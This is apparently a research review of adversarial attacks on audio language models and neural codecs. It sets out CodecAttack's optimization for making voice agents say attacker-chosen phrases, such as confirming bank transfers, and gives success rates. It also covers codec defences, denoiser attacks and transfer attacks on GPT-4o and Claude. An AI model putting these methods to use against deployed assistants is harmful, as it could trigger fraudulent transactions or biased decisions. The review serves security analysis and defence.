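CodecAttack, which *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* introduced in May 2026, tries to make an audio language model output a phrase of the attacker's choice. Such models take sound as input and answer in text. In the test scenarios, the phrase might make a bank's voice agent confirm a transfer, recommend a job candidate, or clear a song of copyright claims. The attacker encodes an ordinary recording with EnCodec, skips the quantization, and looks for a change $\delta$ to the latent $z$ that solves

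$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(C_b(D(z+\delta))),\, y^*\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

Here $D$ is EnCodec's decoder, $C_b$ is compression at bitrate $b$ with Opus (a conventional codec common in calls and messaging), $f$ is the audio model, and $\mathcal{L}$ is smallest when the model outputs the phrase $y^*$. The search takes 1,000 steps. After a warm-up without compression, every other step compresses the sound at a random bitrate between 16 and 128 kbps. Opus provides no gradient, so the attack runs Opus but computes gradients as if it had returned its input unchanged.

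The attacker has the weights of both EnCodec and the audio model. The three models tested, Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, are all open, and an attack computed on one doesn't work on the other two. The only unseen parts are MP3 and AAC compression, which the search doesn't use. Both are conventional codecs, so the tests include no unseen or closed neural codec.

The table compares CodecAttack with an attack that changes the waveform directly. Both attacks use the same number of steps and the same training on Opus, and their overall error is similar. The table gives the percentage of 50 banking requests for which Qwen2-Audio's output contained the exact phrase.

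| Compression | Latent attack | Waveform attack |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, 16 kbps | 10 | 2 |
| Opus, 32 kbps | 50 | 16 |
| Opus, 64 kbps | 80 | 24 |
| Opus, 192 kbps | 88 | 26 |
| MP3, 32 kbps | 8 | 10 |
| MP3, 64 kbps | 74 | 22 |
| MP3, 192 kbps | 90 | 22 |
| AAC, 64 to 192 kbps | 2 | 0 |

*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* concludes that changes made in the latent space survive compression better than changes made to the waveform. The latent attack is much more successful, but compression may not be the main reason. Opus at 192 kbps alters speech very little, yet the waveform attack already fails on three quarters of the recordings at that bitrate. Between 192 and 32 kbps, the latent attack keeps 57% of its successes and the waveform attack keeps 62%. The waveform attack therefore seems to have been weaker before compression had much effect. Results on uncompressed audio would have settled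 this, but the comparison doesn't include any.

Some evidence suggests that the latent attack puts its changes where Opus is more likely to preserve them. These changes have 88.4% of their energy below 4 kHz, where Opus spends most of its bits, compared with 70.1% for the waveform attack. This low-frequency concentration comes mostly from EnCodec's decoder, which produces very little sound above 4 kHz in response to any change in the latent, even a random one. Within a given frequency band, though, Opus preserves both attacks' changes about equally well.

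Working in the latent space is also not enough at low bitrates. For one of the music tasks, success at 32 kbps and below reached up to 60% when the search included Opus, but fell to zero when it did not. The attacker therefore needs to know roughly what kind of compression to expect.

Both attacks add substantial noise, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 5.8 dB, so the error has about a quarter of the energy of the speech. For the latent attack, some of this is ordinary EnCodec error. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026) measured 9.07 dB for unaltered speech passed through EnCodec without quantization. If that figure applies here, nearly half of the latent attack's error comes from EnCodec rather than the attack, so the waveform attack did worse despite having a larger perturbation budget.

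At 64 kbps, the attack on Qwen2.5-Omni succeeded on 76% to 93% of recordings after Opus, 73% to 84% after MP3 and 43% to 80% after AAC, depending on the task. When the job candidate spoke Mandarin, the success rate never exceeded 21%. On the banking task, Audio Flamingo 3 produced the target phrase in 40% of cases after Opus at 64 kbps, 24% after MP3 and none after AAC.

*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* also repeated the attack on 19 pieces of music, replacing EnCodec with two other neural codecs, Mimi and DAC. Without compression, the EnCodec version succeeded on all 19 pieces and the other two on seven each. Their success rates changed little after Opus compression at 64 kbps. This test changes the codec the attacker uses to build the sound, but the sound still has to get through the same conventional formats. The codecs are hard to compare because the EnCodec version's changes were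 on average slightly stronger than the music itself (−1.1 dB), while the DAC version's were much weaker (13.7 dB), so loudness may explain some of EnCodec's perfect score.

A second latent-space attack appeared in June 2026 in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani, 2026). It uses a trained network to change DAC's latent in under 7 milliseconds, fast enough for live sound. The attack made a speaker-verification system accept a recording as a chosen speaker 99.8% of the time. The attacker needs the victim model's weights to train the network, and the tests put no further codec between the altered sound and the victim. DAC is used here to make the adversarial audio and is not a target or a channel. Bhattacharya and colleagues call the changes highly transferable, but they leave black-box transfer to future work.

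### Watermarks that pass through unseen codecs

Better evidence on unseen neural codecs comes from watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify a recording. A watermark that has to survive compression faces much the same problem as an attack that treats the codec as a channel. Chen, Lai and colleagues address it in *Latent-Mark* (2026) by altering the waveform so that its latent moves in a secret direction $v_c$. For codec $c$ and a recording $s$ with $L$ latent vectors $z_{c,t}$, the strength of the mark is the average

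$$\bar{p}_c(s) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\langle z_{c,t}, v_c\rangle.$$

The detector reports a watermark if this average is higher than is normal for unmarked sound. In the basic version, an algorithm sorts the entries in the codec's own table into two clusters, and the direction $v_c$ points from the centre of one to the centre of the other.

A second version works on a set of codecs $C$ at once. It looks for a waveform change $\delta$ that solves

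$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{\max\big(0,\ \tau_c - \bar{p}_c(s+\delta)\big)}{\alpha_c} \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where $\tau_c$ is the detection threshold for each codec. Dividing by $\alpha_c$, the typical shortfall for unmarked sound, stops a codec with large latent values from dominating the sum. An attacker could replace the watermark term with a measure of damage.

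In the main test, Chen and colleagues compressed the marked recordings with SNAC, an RVQ codec, at a sampling rate of 24 kHz. Marks made on that codec survived in 58% to 93% of recordings, depending on the dataset, with an average of 77%. The joint version, made on SNAC at 32 kHz and DAC at two sampling rates but not on SNAC at 24 kHz, survived in 53% to 78%, with an average of 70%. Three older watermarks survived in at most 8% of recordings.

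They then tested marks on other codecs, counting only marks that had already survived SNAC at 24 kHz. The table shows their results averaged over five datasets. The numbers after the codec names are sampling rates in kHz.

| Codecs used to make the mark | SNAC 44 | EnCodec 48 | DAC 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAC 24 only, cluster direction | 98.4% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| SNAC 24 only, random direction | 62.2% | 41.4% | 73.1% |
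| SNAC 32, DAC 16, DAC 44 | 94.1% | 96.5% | 90.3% |
| SNAC 32, EnCodec 24, EnCodec 32 | 96.0% | 99.7% | 86.8% |
| SNAC 24, DAC 24, EnCodec 24 | 90.2% | 97.5% | 82.4% |
| SNAC 24, DAC 44, FunCodec | 60.5% | 64.4% | 67.0% |
| SNAC 24, FunCodec, APCodec | 60.8% | 65.8% | 59.4% |

Chen and colleagues' results don't strongly support their conclusion that working on several codecs improves transfer as long as one of them belongs to the target's family. A mark made on SNAC alone, with the cluster direction, did as well as or better than almost every mark made on several codecs together. The set that included DAC 24 did worse on DAC 24 than sets without it, and adding FunCodec to a set with two close relatives of the targets gave some of the lowest rates in the table. The choice of direction mattered at least as much as the choice of codecs.

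The rates are also higher than an attacker or a watermark's owner should expect, because they exclude marks that failed on SNAC. On environmental recordings from one dataset, only 58% of the single-codec marks succeeded on SNAC. The table also omits how often the detector reports a mark in unmarked sound after compression. Before compression, the joint version reported a mark in up to 20% of unmarked recordings in some datasets.

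Brulec and colleagues tested a similar idea with fewer of these problems. Their method, DeltaMark, embeds a given 16-bit message by adding the same change to EnCodec's latent for every recording. DAC was not used in training, yet the mark remained detectable in 96.5% to 99.5% of recordings after DAC compression, with false alarms in at most 0.4%. After compression with TiCodec, another neural codec not used in training, only 6.9% of the marks were detectable. AudioSeal, an older watermark added to the waveform, survived DAC in 55% to 91% of recordings and never survived TiCodec.

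Part of DeltaMark's advantage may come from using a stronger mark. Its mark is 15.5 dB below an EnCodec reconstruction, while AudioSeal's is 27.2 dB below the original recording, so DeltaMark adds roughly 15 times as much energy. How that energy is distributed across the latent channels also matters. When Brulec and colleagues passed marks through EnCodec at 24 kbps, 46% of the original shift remained along its own direction, compared with 24% for random latent changes of equal size. Shuffling the mark in time made little difference, but shuffling it across the 128 latent channels removed nearly all of the advantage.

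*NeuMark* (2026), another latent-space watermark, performed worst on codecs like WavTokenizer, which uses only one table of codes. Such a codec must fit all the essential speech information into one code per time step, which leaves little room for anything else. An attack that has to pass through the codec would face the same limit.

These results are relevant only to the transfer of attacks that use the codec as a channel. A watermark survives because the unseen codec reproduces the change. All codecs are trained to reproduce their input, so it is not surprising that a change EnCodec preserves also gets through DAC. To break an unseen codec, an attacker has to find audio that it reproduces badly, so a high survival rate for watermarks is little help in predicting whether a distortion attack would transfer.

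### The safest number of tables depends on the attack

A codec can also act as a defence by removing adversarial changes from audio before it reaches a speech recogniser. Prescott and colleagues tested this with EnCodec, DAC and Mimi in front of two recognisers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. They varied the number of RVQ tables from 2 to 32 and measured the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken.

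The first attack targeted only the recogniser, not the codec. Changing each audio sample by at most 0.001, on a scale from −1 to 1, raised Whisper's error rate from 5.3% to 38.5%. Passing the attacked audio through EnCodec at 4.5 kbps lowered the error rate to 10.5%, while Opus at the same bitrate lowered it to 19.2%. Random noise within the same limit had no measurable effect. An intermediate number of tables often worked best, because using very few damages the speech and using very many preserves the attack.

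An attacker who knows about the codec can try to account for it. One common method runs the codec at every step but computes gradients as if it returned its input unchanged, as CodecAttack does with Opus. Against EnCodec with six tables and a limit of 0.005, this method left Whisper's error rate at 7.1%. An ordinary attack with the same limit raised it to 76.8% when there was no codec.

The codec looked much less safe against a method that uses its tables. Instead of picking the nearest entry, this attack takes a weighted average of all the entries, with weights

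$$w_{k,j} \propto \exp\!\left(-\lVert r_k - e_{k,j}\rVert_2^2/\tau\right),$$

where $e_{k,j}$ is entry $j$ of table $k$. The average changes smoothly, so the attacker can compute a gradient. As $\tau$ falls from 1 to 0.1 during the attack, the average moves closer to the real choice of a single entry. Prescott and colleagues always used the codec's normal quantization to measure the result. The error rate rose substantially for small and intermediate numbers of tables, and the advantage of an intermediate number largely disappeared. More tables now often meant fewer errors or made no difference, although DAC with Whisper was an exception.

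This new pattern may also change. The attack lowered $\tau$ in the same way for every codec, even though latent values differ in size between codecs, and Prescott and colleagues do not present the results as a worst case.

All these attackers had the recogniser's weights, but the methods required different access to the codec. The method that treats the codec as an identity map only has to run it, about 800 times per recording in this test, while the stronger method needs the codec's tables. Keeping the codec's weights secret might therefore give some protection. However, Räber and colleagues got around the same obstacle on image codecs by training an imitation of the codec, which worked better than the identity assumption. Prescott and colleagues did not try this.

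### Speech denoisers

Speech denoisers, networks that remove background noise from recordings, are the closest relatives of audio codecs for which anyone has tested whether a distortion attack transfers. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) made four public denoisers output gibberish. They hid the adversarial noise under louder sounds in the same recording, at least 12 dB below the level where a standard model of hearing predicts people would notice it. Each attack took about an hour on a data-centre GPU.

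Fifteen audio researchers checked the results for three of the denoisers. They could tell altered recordings from clean ones 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and could transcribe almost none of the words in the denoisers' output. An attacker with access to the weights can therefore ruin a denoiser's output with very quiet changes to its input.

The table shows the results when Schwarzer and colleagues tested each attack on the other denoisers. It uses STOI, a measure that predicts how intelligible speech is. A positive number means the denoiser's output was more intelligible than the recording it received, and a negative number means it was less intelligible.

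| Attack computed on | Demucs | Full-SubNet+ | FRCRN | MP-SENet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demucs | −1.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Full-SubNet+ | 0.05 | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| FRCRN | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.99 | 0.08 |
| MP-SENet | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −1.25 |

Without an attack, the denoisers improved STOI by an average of about 0.04, so the transferred attacks did no visible harm. Attacks also failed to transfer between three published Demucs checkpoints (sets of trained weights). To make transfer more likely, Schwarzer and colleagues computed attacks on two checkpoints at once, allowed noise 12 dB louder, and tested them on the third. This degraded the speech somewhat but did not make it unintelligible.

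The Demucs result suggests that a shared architecture is not a reliable basis for expecting attacks to transfer. Among image codecs, Bychkov and colleagues found strong transfer between versions of one design, while Chen and Ma found little. The denoiser results are closer to Chen and Ma's.

The requirement that the attack be inaudible may explain much of the failure. Schwarzer and colleagues note that audible attacks did transfer between denoisers in an earlier study. Transfer between speech recognisers also depends on the method. In *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods*, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023) found that plain attacks on an open recogniser worked on three commercial ones for only one or two recordings out of 20. Randomly zeroing parts of the audio at each step raised this to between 11 and 13. They also queried the commercial services while building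 each attack, so this was not pure transfer.

Denoisers are a fair comparison for codecs because both take in a waveform and return one that should sound much the same. An attacker targeting either has to spoil a whole recording instead of changing one label.

The four denoisers have no quantizer, so tests on them don't show whether RVQ is more likely to remove a transferred perturbation or amplify it by flipping codes. Schwarzer and colleagues say that denoisers built on discrete codes would need new attack techniques. Denoisers are also trained to discard everything except speech, while general audio codecs have to keep music and background sounds too. A codec might therefore pass on a transferred perturbation that a denoiser would remove, although passing it on unchanged would not count as a failure of the codec.

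### What is known about audio codecs as targets

Results on denoisers suggest that an attacker who has an audio codec's weights could probably find quiet changes to the input that badly distort its output, but no published test confirms this. Liu, Guo and colleagues found that many codes can change while the sound stays almost the same. That doesn't settle the question, because they looked at ordinary changes in context, and an attacker would search for the rare code changes that do affect the sound.

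File inflation is a much smaller problem for neural audio codecs than for image codecs. In plain RVQ, every code takes 10 bits whatever the sound, so one second of EnCodec audio with eight tables always takes 6,000 bits. A codec loses this protection if it adds an entropy model to shorten common codes, or uses more tables for difficult sounds, because an attacker could then craft audio that takes more bits.

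Nobody seems to have looked for two different recordings that compress to the same codes. With eight codebooks, ten seconds of sound produces 6,000 codes, and all of them would have to match. But the attacker would only need to place each residual somewhere inside the region that maps to the matching code, and successful collisions on some image codecs show that such a search can work.

Audio codecs also have a possible weakness that matters less for image codecs. Many speech models use the codes as their vocabulary, so a change that leaves the decoded sound intact can still cause errors in a model that takes the codes as input. *StableToken* (2025) reports that imperceptible noise can drastically change the output of speech tokenizers, the networks that turn speech into codes for a language model. When Liu, Guo and colleagues trained a codec to give more consistent codes, a speech generator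 built on it made fewer word errors. Neither study used adversarial changes or tested transfer, so it is still unknown whether an attacker could change the codes of a hidden codec more reliably than random noise does.

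## What changes when the codec is a closed product

Nobody appears to have published an attack on a closed commercial neural codec for images, video or sound. Kovalev and colleagues wrote in 2024 that research on the robustness of neural image codecs had covered only open-source ones, and the October 2026 survey by Lu and colleagues names no attack on a closed product. This may be because such attacks are hard, because few closed neural codecs seem to be in wide use, or because anyone who broke one had good reason not to publish.

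An attacker's chances of success depend mostly on which parts of the codec reach users. A published standard reveals nearly everything, and an app provides a working copy even if the weights stay hidden. If the model runs only on a company's servers, the attacker may see only its output.

### JPEG AI and the encoders built for it

JPEG AI is the most open case. ISO published the standard's core specification, ISO/IEC 6048-1, in September 2025 and sells it for 227 Swiss francs (ISO, 2025). According to JPEG, the committee that developed the standard, the reference software includes an encoder, a decoder and training scripts. The International Telecommunication Union, which issues the standard jointly with ISO, published its edition of the software in 2026, although JPEG's work plan still lists ISO's edition as under development. Kovalev and colleagues had the source code of earlier versions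 of the software and needed only minor changes to its interface to attack the codec.

An attacker with the reference software has full access to one JPEG AI codec, but a given product may use a different one. Esenlik, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Overview of the JPEG AI Learning-Based Image Coding Standard* that the standard fixes the decoding process and describes encoding only for information. Any encoder that writes valid files therefore conforms. They add that products rarely use the reference software directly.

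The decoder can also vary, since each file can be opened with any of up to three. Lu and colleagues put their complexity at about 8,000 to more than 200,000 multiply-and-add operations per pixel. All three share the same entropy decoding, which uses integer arithmetic and gives identical results on every device. After entropy decoding, implementations may differ slightly from the reference.

The attacker therefore knows how the receiver will recover the latent, but not which network will turn it into an image. A distortion attack tuned to the heaviest decoder might do less harm on a phone that uses the lightest one. A file-size attack doesn't have this problem, because the size is fixed before anyone chooses a decoder.

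Another published standard, IEEE 1857.11, has three profiles of increasing complexity. The survey by Lu and colleagues suggests that the middle profile builds on NLAIC, one of the codecs that Chen and Ma attacked with full access, so standardization alone doesn't filter out fragile designs.

### The half of a codec that has to be shared

Chen and Ma assume that attackers have full access, because codecs have to work across many devices and are therefore usually public.

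Every device that opens a JPEG AI file needs the decoder and the entropy model. But an encoder only has to produce files that the decoder can read, so a phone maker could train its own encoder, keep it private, and still send pictures that every JPEG AI device can open.

How much does a public decoder help an attacker? Write $E$ for the encoder and $G$ for the decoder, and ignore rounding. The gradient of the damage is then

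$$\nabla_{x^*} \lVert G(E(x^*)) - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 = 2\, J_E^{\top} J_G^{\top}\, (\hat{x}^* - \hat{x}),$$

where the matrices $J_E$ and $J_G$ describe how the output of each half responds to small changes in its input. The attacker can compute $J_G$ exactly but has to guess $J_E$. In other words, they can find latents that decode badly, but they can't tell which pictures the private encoder would turn into those latents.

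An attacker's substitute encoder should match the hidden one more closely than in an ordinary transfer attack if both were made for the same decoder. Unlike two separately trained codecs, these encoders must map an ordinary image to roughly the same latent representation, or the decoder would reconstruct it wrongly. But they need not agree on unusual inputs, such as adversarial images. Computing I-FGSM or another standard attack through one JPEG AI encoder and testing it on another with the same decoder would show how well the attack transfers. Nobody seems to have tried this, although the published training scripts would make it fairly easy.

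The fragile part may also be in the public half of the codec, the decoder. Wu and colleagues traced distortion through several older codecs and found that most of the amplification came from a normalization layer in the decoder. This may not apply to JPEG AI, whose two lighter decoders use only simple operations such as convolution and ReLU.

A public decoder also makes keeping the encoder private much less useful if the compressed files are public, a consequence Chen and Ma don't discuss. If a photo service uses a private JPEG AI encoder and lets users download the compressed files, anyone can run the public entropy decoder on a file and read the rounded latent values the encoder wrote, with 160 channels for brightness and 96 for colour. With enough pictures and their latents, an attacker could train an imitation of the encoder. Räber and colleagues needed only decoded pictures when they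 imitated codecs to fool a classifier.

### A codec inside an app

*Satin* (Dani and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a speech codec of the same name that Microsoft was then using for all two-party calls in Teams and Skype. The codec needs as little as 6 kbps because it sends only certain parameters of the lower frequencies. Neural networks in the decoder estimate the higher frequencies from these parameters and a little side information. Microsoft's engineers cut the computation by nearly 40% so that the codec could run on all their users' devices. The post, last updated in August 2022, explains the approach but doesn't give the networks' architecture or weights.

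Satin is a borderline neural codec, because Dani and Srinivasan mention neural networks only in the decoder and describe the encoder as based on knowledge of speech production and hearing. To exploit the networks, an attacker would have to alter the speech so that the decoder produces badly wrong high frequencies from ordinary-looking low-frequency parameters. Any damage would probably be brief, because Satin encodes each packet independently and one bad packet has no obvious way to spoil the next, unlike a bad frame in most neural video codecs.

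Someone with two accounts can play a sound into one end of a call and record the whole decoded signal at the other, which amounts to query access. Liu, Yu and colleagues (*When Evil Calls*, 2022) built a digital version of this set-up with two laptops and a Zoom meeting, to attack speech recognisers rather than the codec. If the sound has to play in real time, 10,000 queries with a ten-second clip take about 28 hours, which is slow but feasible.

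Video codecs may be easier to query. Deep Render, a London company that developed neural codecs, was sold to InterDigital in October 2025, according to Advanced Television's *InterDigital acquires Deep Render* (2025). Streaming Learning Center's *InterDigital's Deep Render Bet*, by a consultant who had worked for Deep Render, reports that the company's codec runs in FFmpeg and plays in VLC, two free and widely used video programs, and that it performs well on Apple's neural processors. An outsider with the right build of FFmpeg could encode any video, see the file size and the picture, and repeat this as often as their computer allowed.

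It is unclear how closed this codec will remain. Streaming Learning Center suggests that InterDigital could keep it proprietary or feed parts of it into H.267, the planned successor to H.266. If parts go into H.267, outsiders would eventually have a specification to work from. InterDigital also publishes CompressAI, but that doesn't show whether Deep Render's design resembles the codecs in it.

Apple's PICO shows that a large company's codec need not be secret. StreamingMeme's *Neural codecs get real* reports that the release includes code and models. Tatwawadi, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression*, searched automatically through millions of network configurations for ones that ran fast enough on a device, so an outsider could hardly have guessed the exact architecture if Apple had kept it private. There is no clear sign yet that any Apple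 product uses PICO.

### Does shipping a model give it away?

The best-known measurements of model protection in apps are five years old. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2021) examined 46,753 popular apps and identified 1,468 that used machine learning. Of these, 41% did not protect their models at all. The study also extracted models from 66% of the protected apps using fairly simple techniques.

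These models mostly did jobs such as recognising faces and bank cards, so the percentages are not estimates for codecs. App makers may also protect models better now, and a codec built into an operating system or a chip could be harder to extract than one in an ordinary app. But a codec for live calls has little computing time to spare for protection, and Satin's developers already struggled to make the networks run fast enough. It would be unwise to assume that a widely installed codec's weights will stay secret for its whole life.

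An attacker who wants to fool a classifier that takes the codec's output may not need to extract the codec's weights, because anyone with the app can run the codec and train an imitation of it. An imitation is less promising for attacking the codec itself, so hiding the weights still gives some protection.

### A codec that stays on the server

Google DeepMind offers its music generator Lyria RealTime only through an API. According to *Live Music Models* (2025), by DeepMind's Lyria Team, a language model generates codes for SpectroStream, a neural audio codec based on residual vector quantization, and SpectroStream's decoder turns the codes into sound.

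Users of Lyria RealTime have no obvious way to attack its codec. *MazzikaAI* (2026) describes an accompaniment tool built on the service, which takes a text prompt and some settings and returns 48 kHz stereo sound. It takes no recording that an attacker could perturb. A strange prompt might lead the language model to write codes that decode badly, but that would be an attack on the language model. It would also be slow, because changes to Lyria's settings take effect only between two-second chunks, according to *DEMON* (2026), a paper on a rival system.

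Google has, however, released the weights of a closely related model, Magenta RealTime, which also uses SpectroStream and runs on the user's own machine. One of its features mixes the user's live audio with the generated music and encodes the result as context for the next chunk, so anyone who runs that feature locally has both the codec's encoder and its decoder. If Google's servers run the same SpectroStream weights, keeping Lyria RealTime on a server hides its language model but not its codec.

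The live-audio feature would give an attacker a limited way to influence the generated music if a server offered it. Magenta RealTime generates sound with 16 of SpectroStream's 64 tables, but its context keeps only the codes from the first four. A perturbation that changed only codes from later tables would not affect the music that follows.

A photo service that compressed uploads with a private neural codec would be easier to attack than Lyria, because it would accept pictures from anyone. If it sent the neural files to users' phones, the decoder would have to be on the phones. If it converted the pictures to JPEG first, the attacker would see the damage only after this second compression.

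| Deployment | What an outsider gets | Resulting access |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG AI | Decoder, reference encoder and training scripts | Full access to the reference codec, partial access to a product with its own encoder |
| Satin, in Teams and Skype | A working copy on the user's device | Queries that return the decoded sound, and the weights if extraction succeeds |
| Lyria RealTime | Music generated from text | No input to the codec, but an open relative to use as a substitute |

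### Other obstacles

An attacker who has a good substitute model or can query the codec still faces obstacles that laboratory tests mostly leave out. Almost none of the evidence about these obstacles comes from closed codecs.

| Obstacle | Measured | Inferred for a closed codec |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown codec family | Most attacks weaken sharply between unlike public codecs | The same, or worse if the design is unusual |
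| Unknown bitrate setting | Public image codecs give conflicting results | Rate control makes the setting harder to predict |
| Resizing | It blunts some attacks on classifiers | It removes fine patterns but not coarse ones |
| Hardware arithmetic | Lower precision stopped nearly all exact file collisions | Little effect on distortion or file size |
| Silent updates | Attacks failed between checkpoints of one speech denoiser but partly survived between JPEG AI versions | A stored attack may stop working without warning |
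| Rate limits | Speech services charge for queries and cap them | The same for a server, but not for a codec on the attacker's device |

Services often have a target file size rather than a fixed quality setting. Lu and colleagues describe how JPEG AI can meet such a target by encoding the picture repeatedly, first to choose a model near the right bitrate and then to refine the parameters. A file-size attack would then reduce the picture's quality instead of filling the victim's storage, because the encoder would lower the quality until the file fit. The repeated encoding would also take extra computing time on the server. Neither effect seems to have been measured.

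Hurtik and Sochor note that resizing, JPEG compression and reduced colour depth are standard defences against attacks on classifiers by someone with no access. Chen and Ma considered resizing and reduced colour depth for codecs but rejected both because they degrade ordinary pictures too much. A service that already shrinks every upload has accepted that loss of quality. Halving a picture's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels erases a fine chequered pattern but hardly changes a pattern 20 pixels wide. An attacker who knew the new size could include the resizing in the gradient calculation, since it is a weighted average, but one who guessed wrong might lose most of the attack's effect.

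Differences in arithmetic matter mainly for collisions, which need every bit to match. Companies often convert a codec's networks from floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers to make them run faster, but this changes the weights only slightly and leaves the codec in the same family. Converting NLAIC to fixed-point arithmetic didn't make it robust to Chen and Ma's white-box attack, though Chen and Ma didn't test whether an attack computed on one version worked on the other.

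The cost of queries can be large or trivial, depending on the attack method. Liu, Yu and colleagues estimate that an older attack on speech recognisers would need 300,000 queries for a ten-second clip, costing up to $1,200 on Google's service. Their own method needs fewer than 1,500, or about $6 at the same price. They also note that services limit the number of queries and may raise an alarm when someone keeps sending similar recordings. Those limits would matter for a codec on a server, but not for an attacker who runs the codec offline.

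Neural codecs can damage images even without an attack. Chen and Ma compressed a picture 50 times in a row with a neural codec and saw clear damage that JPEG did not cause. Pictures shared online often go through several rounds of compression, so a transferred attack may be altered before it reaches a closed codec, and the codec may produce errors of its own that look like the effects of an attack.

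### Attacks that did work on closed systems

The nearest evidence about closed image systems comes from multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures. In the 2025 workshop paper *Transferable Visual Adversarial Attacks for Proprietary Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hu, Yu and colleagues used other models to craft altered pictures, then gave them to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The table shows the attacks' best success rates.

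| Task | Limit, in steps out of 255 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a picture | 8 | 84.8% | 47.1% |
| Reading text in a picture | 16 | 31% | 24% |

Secrecy didn't prevent transfer here. Unlike Chen and Ma, Hu and colleagues designed their method for transfer, improving the substitute models, the loss function and the data. Similar improvements might produce more transfer between codecs than anyone has reported.

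There are good reasons to expect transferred attacks to work less well on codecs than on classifiers or models that describe pictures. Those models have to recognise much the same objects, while codecs don't have to share any such concepts. A partly successful attack on a codec may also do no noticeable damage.

The attacks were much less successful at making models misread text, even with twice the permitted change. This result may be more relevant to codecs, because reading, like compression, depends on small local details. It is only suggestive, though, because making a model misread a word may simply be harder than making it misdescribe a scene.

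Hurtik and Sochor argue that attackers of a deployed system usually have no copy of the model and no chance to query it. They cite an attack that cut the accuracy of a commercial celebrity-recognition service from 100% to about 15%. The attacker had only ten pictures of faces and used a tiny autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, as a substitute for the hidden model. The substitute resembles a codec, but we can't infer much about codecs as targets from this attack because the model that failed was a recogniser.

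Liu, Yu and colleagues tried to make commercial speech recognisers transcribe a chosen command after the sound had passed through Zoom, Teams, Skype, Webex or Google Meet. Both the recognisers and the conferencing software were closed, and the researchers could see only the final transcript. They report close to 100% success against Google's speech-to-text service, with the added noise about 17 dB below the original sound.

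The channel was a serious obstacle for methods that ignored it. When Liu, Yu and colleagues sent eight earlier attacks through Zoom, six failed on all ten recordings and one succeeded once. The eighth, OCCAM, succeeded every time, but its signal-to-noise ratio fell from 15.33 to 9.42 dB, so the noise was much easier to hear. They found that the apps filtered out very low and very high frequencies, suppressed sounds that resembled noise, and gave slightly different results each time they played the same recording. An attack on the codec inside a call app would have to work despite all of this.

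These calls may be the closest any published attack has come to a closed codec with neural parts, since Microsoft had introduced Satin for two-party calls in Teams and Skype by then. But the codec was only part of the channel. The attack succeeded because enough of the altered sound came through, and this does not show that Satin or any other codec malfunctioned.

### Is secrecy worth keeping?

Keeping the weights secret takes the company little effort and probably offers some protection. On public codecs, the file-size and query attacks made without the weights did far less damage than white-box attacks. Attackers who have to build substitutes, collect outputs and adapt to updates will spend more time and money than they would if they could download the weights, and many will give up or choose an easier target.

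However, this protection disappears for every user at once if someone extracts the model and shares it. It is also weak when a company's codec is a lightly modified public one, because an attacker who recognises the model family already has a good substitute. A company that keeps its weights hidden could easily overestimate how secret its codec is if it built the model on a public architecture or released a close relative.

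Secrecy also delays outside testing. Kovalev and colleagues tested JPEG AI before the standard was published. Nobody outside Microsoft could have done the same for Satin without getting hold of the model. The owner of a closed codec may have tested it thoroughly, but users can't check that, and the owner's engineers may share the blind spots of the people who designed it.

A company could keep its weights private but give them to outside testers under contract and publish the results, including those from white-box attacks. The white-box results would show how vulnerable the codec could be if its weights leaked, which black-box tests can't show.

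A codec's encoder is easier to repair than its decoder. Lu and colleagues point out that a standard has to keep its decoders stable while models continue to improve. Replacing a decoder could make old files unreadable, so a weakness there may last for years. A company that discovered an attack could retrain the encoder to resist it and release it in an ordinary update without changing anyone's stored pictures, as long as existing decoders could read the new encoder's files. No one has shown how much of a codec's fragility an encoder-only repair could remove.
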